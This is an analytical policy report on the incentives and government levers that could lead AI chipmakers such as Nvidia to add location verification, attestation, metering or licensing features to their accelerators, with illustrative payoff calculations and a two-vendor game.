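# Policy levers that could change chipmakers' incentives to build governance features

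## What the features are and who decides whether chips have them

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. A governance feature lets an outside party verify or limit such a chip's location, identity or use. The feature can be part of the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that the chip loads when it starts) or the server around it. The outside party could be a regulator, an auditor, the chip's manufacturer or, in some proposals, a foreign government.

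Most of the interest in these features comes from US export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers have repeatedly got round the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A regulator who could check remotely where each chip is would be much more likely to notice smuggling. But chipmakers would have to build this function, and they have mostly treated it as a cost and a threat to foreign sales. A government that wants it anyway needs a lever, a measure that changes what a chipmaker gains or loses by building a governance feature.

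### The features, from least to most intrusive

**Attestation** is a chip's cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the firmware it runs. Nvidia fuses secret keys into its GPUs at manufacture, and a signature made with one of these keys shows that the GPU is genuine. In the process Nvidia describes for its current products, a small program on the customer's server collects measurements from the GPU, signed with the GPU's certificate. An Nvidia service compares them with the values an untampered chip should give and returns a pass or a fail. A verifier learns that a particular genuine chip is switched on somewhere with approved firmware, but not where it is or what it is computing.

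Nvidia's monitoring service already offers attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older H100 also has the keys and signing function, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, but the service does not offer attestation for it. The weak point is that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and use another computer to sign in the chip's place, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose identifying each GPU by measurable peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests, which are weak evidence that it would work on a fleet of hundreds of thousands.

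**Location verification** covers any method of establishing which country or site a chip is in, and several methods require no special chip features. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists visits to data centres, video walkthroughs, checks of shipping papers, and a scheme in which the owner must send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The method that uses the chip itself is ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server times the chip's signed reply so that the verifier can calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server. This needs a firmware update and a network of servers but probably no changes to the chip's hardware, and researchers have made a rudimentary version work on the H100.

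**Usage metering** would tell a verifier how much computation a chip has done, and **workload reporting** would describe what the computation was for. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware interfaces, so Ansari rates them the weakest basis for a meter when the chip's owner has a reason to cheat. A tamper-resistant meter would need new hardware. Cloud companies can report a good deal without any chip feature, because they already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

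Reporting of this kind is more intrusive than a location check because it exposes the customer's business. The trade group ITI made that objection to a draft US bill in March 2026, arguing that even alluding to "workload verification methods" would deepen foreign customers' privacy worries (DQIndia, *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*).

**Operating licences** would make a chip work only while someone keeps authorising it. In the version that RAND Corporation researchers call offline licensing, a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs. A block generates a random number, the licensing authority signs it, and the block checks the signature and adds to a usage allowance.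 When the allowance reaches zero, the logic stops working.

Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Chip space is therefore a small obstacle. Development time is a larger one, because no shipping AI chip contains such blocks and designers need years to bring out a new accelerator. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced processors to verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

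**Remote disabling**, or a kill switch, lets someone turn a chip off from a distance. An authority that can refuse to renew an operating licence can already do this slowly, whereas a kill switch would act on command. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could also restrict its own operation when it detects that it is in a country subject to export controls. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. Ansari considers making kill switches secure a research and development problem, and thinks the political problem is harder because few states will buy computers that another state can shut down.

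Location checks are technically separate from a kill switch, though opponents often treat them as a step towards one. A server can time a signed reply from a chip without having any control over the chip. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, also separates the two. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a provision that the bill may not be construed as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. The Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a prohibition, but the quoted words mean only that the bill does not require these features.

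### How ping-based location verification works

GPS is the obvious tool for finding a chip, and it does badly here. Satellite signals may not reach equipment inside a data centre, and they are easy to fake: IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, cites a spoofing attack that cost about $200. The ping method relies on the fact that signals have a top speed. It goes as follows:

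1. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark server checks the signature, which establishes which chip replied, and records how long the round trip took.
4. The verifier converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the one-way travel time is T milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 × T kilometres from the server. A round trip of 10 ms means 5 ms each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

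How useful a reply time is depends on how far the landmark is from the territory it is meant to rule out. Mainland China lies well over 1,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a 10 ms reply to a landmark there rules out mainland China. Seoul is harder because it is closer. IAPS puts the Chinese city of Qingdao about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply in under 6 ms to exclude Qingdao, and parts of the Chinese coast are closer still. Using several landmarks helps because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

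Any delay, including the time the chip takes to compute its signature, widens the circle in which the chip could be. Internet traffic seldom takes the straight route. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travelled 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. So an honest owner with a slow connection may be unable to prove that a chip is in the right country. An owner who deliberately adds delay gets the same result. A circle too wide to clear the chip gives the regulator a reason to send an inspector.

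Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, takes this to mean that attackers can only add delay, not remove it, which is right only if the verifier assumes the fastest possible signal speed. If the verifier calibrates on ordinary internet delays, an attacker can make a chip look nearer than it is by using a private line over unused "dark" fibre, which avoids congestion and detours. Assuming the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, prevents this, and the 10 ms reply then places the chip within 1,500 km. But many honest chips then fail the check. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

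Other weaknesses do not depend on the assumed speed. A chip in a crate cannot reply, so the method would miss diversion during shipping or storage, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. An adversary who gains control of a landmark can falsify the timings, and one who has extracted a chip's key can answer from a computer near the landmark while the chip runs elsewhere. The method should be good at catching a reseller who simply moves chips to China and plugs them in, but it is much weaker against a well-funded state.

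### Who decides

Chip designers have the most say over whether chips include governance features. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators for general sale, Broadcom helps other companies design theirs, and cloud companies such as Google and Amazon have their own chips. Each designer decides what goes onto the silicon and controls which firmware the chip will accept. Changing the silicon can take much longer than changing the firmware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, whereas one IAPS estimate was that location tracking could be added to existing chips in as little as six months.

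The foundry manufactures what the designer sends it and does not add functions that the designer left out. TSMC, in Taiwan, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Foundries matter for governance because nearly all advanced chips pass through a handful of plants, so rules on a few companies can cover almost the whole supply. Ansari warns that this leverage will shrink if manufacturing spreads.

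Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE then build the chips into computers. Customers buy from these companies, directly from Nvidia, or through distributors and many small resellers, so the chip designer may never deal with the company that runs the chips.

That company, the operator, ultimately decides whether a feature does anything, because it chooses whether to install the software and controls the chip's internet connection. Nvidia introduced its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, as optional for customers, and said only on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A policy lever that affects only the designer can therefore produce a feature that goes unused.

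### Export control, and why the argument is mostly about location

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. The rules classify advanced AI chips as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090, with performance thresholds deciding which products count. A seller needs an export licence from the Commerce Department to send a controlled chip to certain destinations or users. The rules still apply when a chip is resold abroad, so a Malaysian firm that resells restricted chips to a Chinese buyer without a licence breaks US law. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does later, unless they had what the rules call knowledge of the diversion.

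Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to an unauthorised place or user. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia to import the chips legally, relabel them and send them on to China. BIS has a small budget and old technology for tracking chips, and its inspectors can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro helped to smuggle chips to China in a scheme that put non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, in place of the real ones. The basic case for attestation in export enforcement is that a fresh signature from a powered-on chip is much harder to fake than a sticker.

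The debate has come to focus mainly on chips' location because smugglers hide where chips end up and most of the technology needed to check this already exists. The main result in Congress is the Chip Security Act. It was still not law on 4 December 2026, when Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill.

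Location checks do not address remote access, though. A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will still pass the check. The US government announced rules on such access on 16 November 2026, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Enforcing them depends on cloud providers knowing who their customers are, which a location check does not reveal.

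### Catching smugglers and verifying a treaty are different jobs

Suppose two governments agree not to train AI models above a certain size. A location check could confirm that every chip is in the data centre its owner declared, and the chips could still be training a forbidden model. Verifying the agreement therefore requires knowing what the chips are doing.

Nuclear treaties offer limited help here. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that an inspector in a data centre could not tell permitted computations from prohibited ones by their physical traces, so the evidence would have to come from the computers themselves. In one scheme from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the operator declares, for each workload, whether it is training or inference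 (running a finished model) and where the model and data sit in memory. Software on the machines then checks that the models, data and code have the required properties. The verifier also has to make sure that no large workload went undeclared and that the operator hasn't mixed doctored chips with compliant ones.

This calls for metering and workload reporting, which are far less mature than location checks. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are generally the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of work, and that another four years would pass before enough chips in use had the feature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes shortening this timeline with secure add-on hardware that checks accelerator use against rules governments could update later. Its developers still expect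 that help from accelerator manufacturers would speed up the work.

Export regulators and treaty verifiers also face different opponents. An export regulator mostly deals with companies that want to avoid getting caught, whereas a treaty verifier may face a state that owns the chips, has its own engineers and can take the chips apart at leisure. Avellar and Grunewald hope that export enforcement will serve as a trial run for treaties, which seems reasonable for inspection routines and chip registries. But export enforcement alone will not produce a way to see what a chip computes.

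### The levers

Governments could try to obtain any of these features by voluntary as well as compulsory means. An amendment dated 28 June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have officials identify chip security mechanisms and "develop incentives" for the whole industry to adopt them. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS certify chips with strong security features and tighten export controls only on chips that lack them. The table lists the main levers, including conditions on support under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States.

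| Lever | Who would use it | What changes for the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences that require location checks | BIS | Some foreign sales depend on the feature |
| Legal requirement on all exported chips | Congress | Every US exporter must comply at the same time |
| Conditions in large chip deals with foreign governments | White House, Commerce Department | A very large order depends on the feature |
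| Requirements set by buyers and for large data centres | Government purchasers, regulators | Chips without the feature lose customers at home as well |
| Penalties for diverted chips, with safe harbours (protection from liability for companies that take specified measures) | Congress, BIS | Smuggling costs the vendor money unless it has taken precautions |
| Payment for the cost | Congress, Commerce Department | Public money covers some of the work |
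| Conditions on CHIPS Act awards, tax credits and government shareholdings | Commerce Department, Treasury | Support that the company already wants depends on the feature |

Export-based levers don't cover chips in American data centres. That hardly matters for anti-smuggling enforcement, but a treaty on AI development would have to cover those chips too.

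## What a chipmaker gains and loses by building a feature

A chipmaker that is deciding whether to build a governance feature has to compare its profits with the feature and without it. Written as an inequality, the rule is to build if

```
G + P + F  >  E + C + D
```

All six terms are amounts of money over the same period, such as a year, and each is the difference that building makes.

| Term | What it covers | Levers that move it |
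|---|---|---|
| G | Margin on sales that the vendor gets or keeps only because it has the feature | Export licences that require location checks; a legal requirement on all exported chips; conditions in foreign chip deals; buyers' requirements |
| P | Public payments | Payment for the cost; conditions on CHIPS Act awards, tax credits and shareholdings |
| F | Expected penalties that the vendor avoids | Penalties for diverted chips, with safe harbours |
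| E | One-off engineering cost | Shared or publicly funded development |
| C | Extra cost of each chip, times the number of chips | Shared or publicly funded development |
| D | Margin on sales lost because customers distrust the feature | A legal requirement on all exported chips, if customers then have no comparable chip without the feature |

G, the vendor's gain from building a feature, includes sales it would otherwise lose. If Congress barred the export of chips without location verification, every export would count towards G and the vendor would almost certainly build the feature. Before the law passes, though, the vendor may still do better by lobbying against it.

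F is the reduction in the probability of a penalty multiplied by the size of the penalty. If a vendor faces a possible $1bn penalty and the feature cuts the chance of it from 5% to 2%, F is $30m. Vendors have probably raised their estimate of the chance of a penalty this autumn, because US authorities are conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, according to Infobae.

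### An illustrative example

These numbers are invented but roughly the right size for a large vendor. Suppose the vendor exports $100bn of chips a year at a 70% gross margin, so it keeps $70bn after paying to make them. A feature that costs $100m to develop would take 0.14% of that $70bn, as much as losing $143m of exports, or about half a day's sales.

If customers' distrust cut exports by 1%, the vendor would lose $700m of margin, seven times the engineering cost. Even a 10% chance of losing 5% of exports has an expected cost of $350m, well above the engineering cost.

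The cost per chip depends on whether the feature needs new parts. Assuming an average price of $25,000, the vendor exports four million chips a year. A firmware feature adds almost nothing to the cost of each chip, but a $25 security component would cost $100m a year.

The sales a feature could gain are on the same scale as the sales it could lose. If a feature opened up an extra 1% of exports, it would pay for its development seven times over in the first year. The decision therefore depends mostly on G minus D, which nobody can measure well in advance. If a government offered to pay the whole engineering bill, this vendor's calculation would change by as much as it would from a small revision to its sales forecast.

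The example overstates D when chips are scarce, because the vendor can sell to another buyer any chips that a distrustful customer turns down. Chips seem to be scarce now. Servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip about five years old, have tripled in price to as much as $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But the vendor also has to consider that a customer that switches suppliers may not come back after the shortage ends.

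### What the engineering costs

The published estimate of E for ping-based location verification is very small. In 2024 IAPS judged that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1m to set up and maintain for several years, and $1m is the margin on 57 chips at the example's prices. The estimate is more than two years old and comes from a think tank, not from a company that would have to support the software in its customers' data centres. But even if the engineering cost 50 times the estimate, it would still cost less than the example assumes.

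IAPS's estimate assumes that the chips already have the hardware they need, and later reporting supports this. Independent technical experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* in May 2025 agreed that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. By December 2025, Nvidia had working location-tracking software and had shown it privately, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

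This became part of Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service that Nvidia now says it will require at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, relaying a story from The Register, reports that the service collects data on power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay. Nvidia has presumably already spent most of the money needed for a country-level check on its recent chips, so engineering cost can't explain much of any remaining reluctance.

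Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman, similarly says that when he raised the technical question in private conversations, Nvidia's representatives responded with the equivalent of "yes, of course we can do it". They put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, Infobae reports. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable.

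A chipmaker has to give up more as a regulator asks for more precise locations. CafeF suggests that Nvidia and BIS could use the service to confirm that chips are in the data centre named on the export licence. Timing alone can't confirm this, because even a 1 ms round trip only places a chip within about 100 km. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which systems regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group together, and the check reveals less about the customer's location. The article notes that the right design depends on how much power, performance and money a vendor will give up for accuracy.

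Hardware features are much more expensive because they can take years to develop. Developing them might also delay the vendor's next product. With a one-week delay, the vendor in the example would receive $1.9bn of export revenue a week late, and customers who couldn't wait might buy elsewhere. E could therefore be large enough to matter for offline licensing or tamper-resistant metering, though it isn't for location checks.

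### What the checks cost to run

Somebody also has to carry out the checks. In September 2026, CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Tavenner's study, identified ping-based verification and physical inspections as the two best methods. In a cost-benefit analysis, it found pinging more cost-effective, and it concluded that the most effective system would probably rely on pings, supported by a small number of inspections.

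Pings cost less than inspections at scale, mainly because an inspector has to travel to each site and look at the racks every time, while a landmark server can time ten thousand more chips for almost nothing. Avellar and Grunewald would use pings first and send an inspector, or ask for a video walkthrough, if something looked wrong. They consider video cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, partly because an operator could now generate the feed with AI.

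According to Infobae, MIT Technology Review reported that CSET had found pinging to be the cheapest option in the Chip Security Act, which would also accept sworn declarations from companies. This claim goes further than CSET's result, which compared the cost-effectiveness of pings and inspections. A sworn declaration surely costs less than a network of servers, but a smuggler could sign a false one.

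A method that is cheap to run may still be bad for the vendor. Pinging could easily have the lowest running cost and the highest D, because it keeps an American company's software running in a foreign customer's data centre. With inspections, the regulator or the chip's owner does most of the work and the vendor doesn't have to change its product. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the bill would allow periodic on-site audits instead of pinging, which would suit air-gapped installations (computers with no connection to outside networks). Opponents doubt that any of this is worth the expense. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in May 2025 that legitimate firms would bear the compliance costs while smugglers would hardly notice.

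### The Chinese regulator's summons

The best-documented case of distrust concerns the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The US government banned its export in April 2025. On 9 May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). That summer, the government allowed sales again on condition that Nvidia hand over 15% of the revenue (Garattoni, *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*).

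At the end of July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia's representatives. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that the subject was American efforts on location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20 chip. The regulator wanted Nvidia to confirm that the chips contained no backdoors, and Nvidia said they had none. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* quotes a blog post by David Reber Jr., Nvidia's security chief, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware."

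After the denial, the Chinese government was still sending companies notices that advised against the H20, especially for government systems and state-owned firms, according to Bloomberg sources cited by Garattoni. On 15 August, CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, asked whether the Chip Security Act was a legitimate security policy or "the overextension of state power". It also claimed that American AI chips might already contain functions for locking licences and monitoring use.

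Nvidia had not announced any location feature when it faced all this, and its software came to light only in December. The Chinese regulator was reacting partly to a bill that Congress had not passed. Reuters also reported that August that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, both in the packaging and inside the machines. Nvidia could not have prevented the tracking through any decision about governance features.

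So a vendor will face some distrust whether or not it builds anything, and D should count only the extra distrust that the feature causes. That extra distrust is probably above zero in China, because the regulator named location tracking as one of its concerns when it summoned Nvidia. We can't infer from the summons how much more Nvidia would have suffered if the feature had been real.

### Whether buyers have switched

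A regulator's summons does not show that buyers cancelled orders, and it is hard to say how many sales Nvidia has lost to distrust. China had another reason to discourage American chips, since it wants its own industry to replace them. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes the policy as an effort to help domestic chipmakers, led by Huawei. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that allowing American chips into China did not appear to be changing its push to develop its own. If China would have replaced the chips anyway, those lost sales do not belong in D.

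Chinese buyers' behaviour since the summons suggests that distrust has not reduced demand much. In December 2025 analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy the H200, a stronger chip that President Trump had just approved for export. In 2026 the authorities granted exceptions to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and often ignored smuggled imports. The authorities could still have real security worries, since the 2025 advice was aimed mainly at state systems and these companies are private. But state-linked organisations have bought chips too. C4ADS, an American non-profit funded mostly by the US government, traced 56 Nvidia chips worth $1.7m that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and says some buyers had ties to the defence and intelligence sectors. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's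 B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, although it couldn't tell where the chips physically were.

The strongest evidence comes from the published weights (numerical parameters) of leading Chinese AI models, which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined for traces of the hardware used to train them. According to Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, DePue found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Blackwell is the generation with Nvidia's expanded attestation functions, but Chinese developers evidently used it anyway, perhaps through data centres abroad. They may not have installed the monitoring software.

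Buyers also have few alternatives to American chips. In testimony in June 2026, Feith cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that American production of AI chips in 2026 would equal about 6.9 million B300s, while Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. Even if Huawei exported its entire output, that would be only around 1 to 2% of the American total. Customers who rejected one American vendor's feature would mostly have to go to another American vendor, a possibility the next section discusses.

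All of this concerns China, where a vendor's legal market is already small. How customers in the Gulf, South-East Asia and Europe would respond matters more, but there are mostly only predictions about that, such as ITI's warning about privacy. CSIS asked whether controls built into chips would preserve trust in American technology, but it did not measure any loss. A customer might plausibly accept a location check but still object to buying chips under a law that could later bring throttling. By CSIS's account of the bill, after the location requirement the Commerce and Defense Departments would study further mechanisms, such as anti-tamper features and limits on what a chip can do, and could make them mandatory within two years.

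A customer could also reasonably worry about security. Lava identified the China Telecom chips through an Nvidia tool that operators install to monitor server health. The tool is meant for internal use, but it sometimes responds to requests from outside and doesn't always require a password. Each additional program that reports on a chip is another one an attacker might find.

But some operators want to know where their chips are. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Such an operator would pay nothing extra for trust and might count the feature as a benefit.

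Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds should give better evidence than any of these predictions. If customers outside China care enough about location checks to switch suppliers, some of the affected neoclouds should reduce their orders or move to AMD in 2027. But the shortage of chips would make the result hard to interpret.

### Sales that a working feature would stop

The inequality leaves out the sales a vendor would lose if a working location check stopped some smuggling, since the vendor earns money on smuggled chips when it first sells them. A vendor that lobbies against the feature is unlikely to mention these lost sales.

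Estimates of how much is diverted differ greatly. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware in October 2026 that diversion amounted to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Court cases include only detected smuggling, but if the share is right, 0.5% of exports in the example is $500m of sales and $350m of margin, more than three times the engineering cost.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) Indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000. At an assumed $12,500 each, the median would represent $8.25bn of sales and nearly $6bn of margin over several years. Culper, a short-selling firm that makes money if Nvidia's share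 price falls, alleges that a significant share of Nvidia's revenue depends on Chinese demand.

This loss is smaller in a shortage, when Nvidia could sell most of the smuggled chips to legitimate customers at similar prices. It also excludes remote rentals, which are part of Culper's allegation but which a location check would not affect. Still, the vendor's incentive runs against what a regulator would want, because the better the feature catches smugglers, the more sales the vendor loses. Penalties for diverted chips address this problem most directly, since they make a smuggled sale worth less to the vendor.

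### Whether verified location could raise sales

Supporters of location checks argue that D leaves out a gain, because vendors would sell more. When officials can't see where chips go, they have to either restrict exports to whole countries or approve them and hope the chips aren't diverted. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that controls on AI chips are hard to target because neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell where the chips end up. If a vendor could show that its chips stayed in Malaysia, BIS would have less reason to refuse a licence for Malaysia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes this argument for the Chip Security Act.

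*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* predicts that such a system would start a "race to the top", in which vendors compete to build better security because it earns them access to allied and neutral countries. The proposal excludes China and Russia, whose governments might be able to defeat the features. That exclusion strengthens the argument in one respect, because the new sales would be in countries whose governments are less likely to object to an American location check.

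The US government has tried something like this. As part of the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which set different limits on AI chips for different groups of countries, BIS created an authorisation for data-centre operators called National Validated End User status. Applicants had to be able to show that chips had not left the approved country, and the rule named delay-based location verification as a way to do so. The Trump administration had abandoned the rule by May 2025, so a vendor that had started designing a feature for it would have lost the expected return within months. This is a serious weakness in G as an incentive for hardware features, since a chip takes years to design and licensing policy can change much faster.

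Vendors have also gained access to markets without building anything. The US government let Nvidia sell the H20 for 15% of revenue, and it let the H200 into China with a 25% charge. On $1bn of sales, 25% is $250m, or two and a half times the engineering cost in the example. A location check would be a cheap substitute for such a charge if the US government accepted it and the customer tolerated it. The Chinese government probably wouldn't tolerate one, but governments in the Gulf or South-East Asia might. A vendor selling there would be weighing a check that costs it very little against a licence it might not otherwise get.

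## Why one chipmaker will not move alone

D, the margin a vendor loses because customers distrust a governance feature, depends on what its rivals do. A customer in Jakarta that dislikes location checks can leave Nvidia only if another vendor sells a comparable chip without them. A vendor might therefore refuse to build a feature first but agree to build it alongside its rivals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that criticises restrictions on access to AI models, argues that adoption is a bigger constraint on governance through hardware than technical feasibility is.

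### A game with two vendors

Suppose two vendors of equal size, A and B, each decide whether to build a location check. The payoffs below are invented and show the change from present profits. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| A does not build | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

If chipmakers A and B both build governance features, each gains 2, perhaps because officials who can see where chips go approve more exports. If only A builds them, wary customers move to B, so A loses 3 and B gains 3.

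If chipmaker B does not build governance features, chipmaker A gets −3 by building them and 0 by holding back. If B builds them, A gets 2 by building and 3 by holding back. A therefore does better by holding back whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So neither builds, and both get 0 when they could have had 2 by both building. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise between them would not fix it, because each would gain 1 by breaking it.

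A uniform mandate is a legal requirement that applies to every vendor of a class of chips at the same time. It rules out the two outcomes in which only one vendor builds the features, so every vendor gets a payoff of 2 with the mandate and 0 without it. The penalty for disobeying must exceed the 1 that a vendor would gain by doing so.

A licence privilege, such as easier export approval for chips that have the feature, adds to the payoff of any vendor that builds. If it is worth 4, the table becomes:

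| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 6, 6 | 1, 3 |
| A does not build | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by building, whatever B does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if B holds back, and 6 instead of 3 if B builds.

More generally, suppose the privilege is worth s. Building alone yields s − 3, which beats 0 only if s is above 3. Building alongside B yields 2 + s, which beats 3 if s is above 1. If s is between 1 and 3, each vendor would build if it expected the other to, but both could still end up not building. The privilege is probably worth less when both vendors have it, since part of its value is access to customers that rivals can't serve. Each vendor would still build whatever the other does, as long as the privilege is worth more than 3 to a vendor that builds alone and more than 1 when both build.

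As the previous section described, chipmakers' trade association opposed the requirements in the Chip Security Act. If the only obstacle were that no chipmaker wants to move alone, chipmakers should be asking Congress for a mandate. They may believe that they would lose out even if all of them built the feature, because it would stop some smuggled sales and might lead to more intrusive requirements. If they are right, a mandate would still get the feature built, but it would leave them worse off than if no one built it. They may also be worried about a competitor that the mandate would not bind.

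### One leader and several smaller rivals

Unlike the two vendors in the game, Nvidia and its rivals are not equals. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that the main chip designers shipped between April and June 2026.

| Designer | Share of computing power shipped | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% | Cloud companies, neoclouds and other buyers worldwide |
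| Google | 25.4% | Google itself and its cloud customers |
| Amazon | 4.6% | Amazon itself and its cloud customers |
| AMD | 4.1% | Mostly Meta and Microsoft, on 2024 estimates |
| Huawei | 3.2% | Chinese customers |

These shares are rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the underlying estimates have 90% confidence intervals that span a factor of about two, and the Amazon figures are the least certain. The measure also uses each chip's rated peak speed, which can differ from its speed in practice.

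Nvidia and AMD are the two large American designers that mainly sell chips to other companies, and Nvidia accounts for about 94% of the computing power they sell between them. If customers for 5% of Nvidia's computing power wanted to switch to AMD, AMD would have to increase its shipments by about three-quarters. AMD depends on the same foundry, TSMC, and would struggle to do that quickly. Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading, a stockbroker, told reporters that data-centre operators can buy from other companies only if those companies can supply them. AMD would therefore gain much less than the 3 in the table, and Nvidia would lose much less than 3 by going first.

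Nvidia would also keep most of the benefit. Suppose officials loosen licensing in proportion to the share of chips they can locate. With 94% of the chips, Nvidia would get about 1.9 of the 2 by building alone, so it would come out ahead if it lost less than 1.9 to AMD. This suggests Nvidia's reluctance has more to do with its own calculation than with rivals waiting for each other to move. Its decision in November to require monitoring at some overseas neoclouds fits this, because no law obliged AMD to do the same. But prosecutors were investigating one of Nvidia's customers at the time, and Nvidia might not have acted without that pressure.

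AMD might not lose much by going first either. Its biggest customers are American companies that have little reason to fear an American location check. It would mainly risk deterring the foreign neoclouds it hopes to win from Nvidia.

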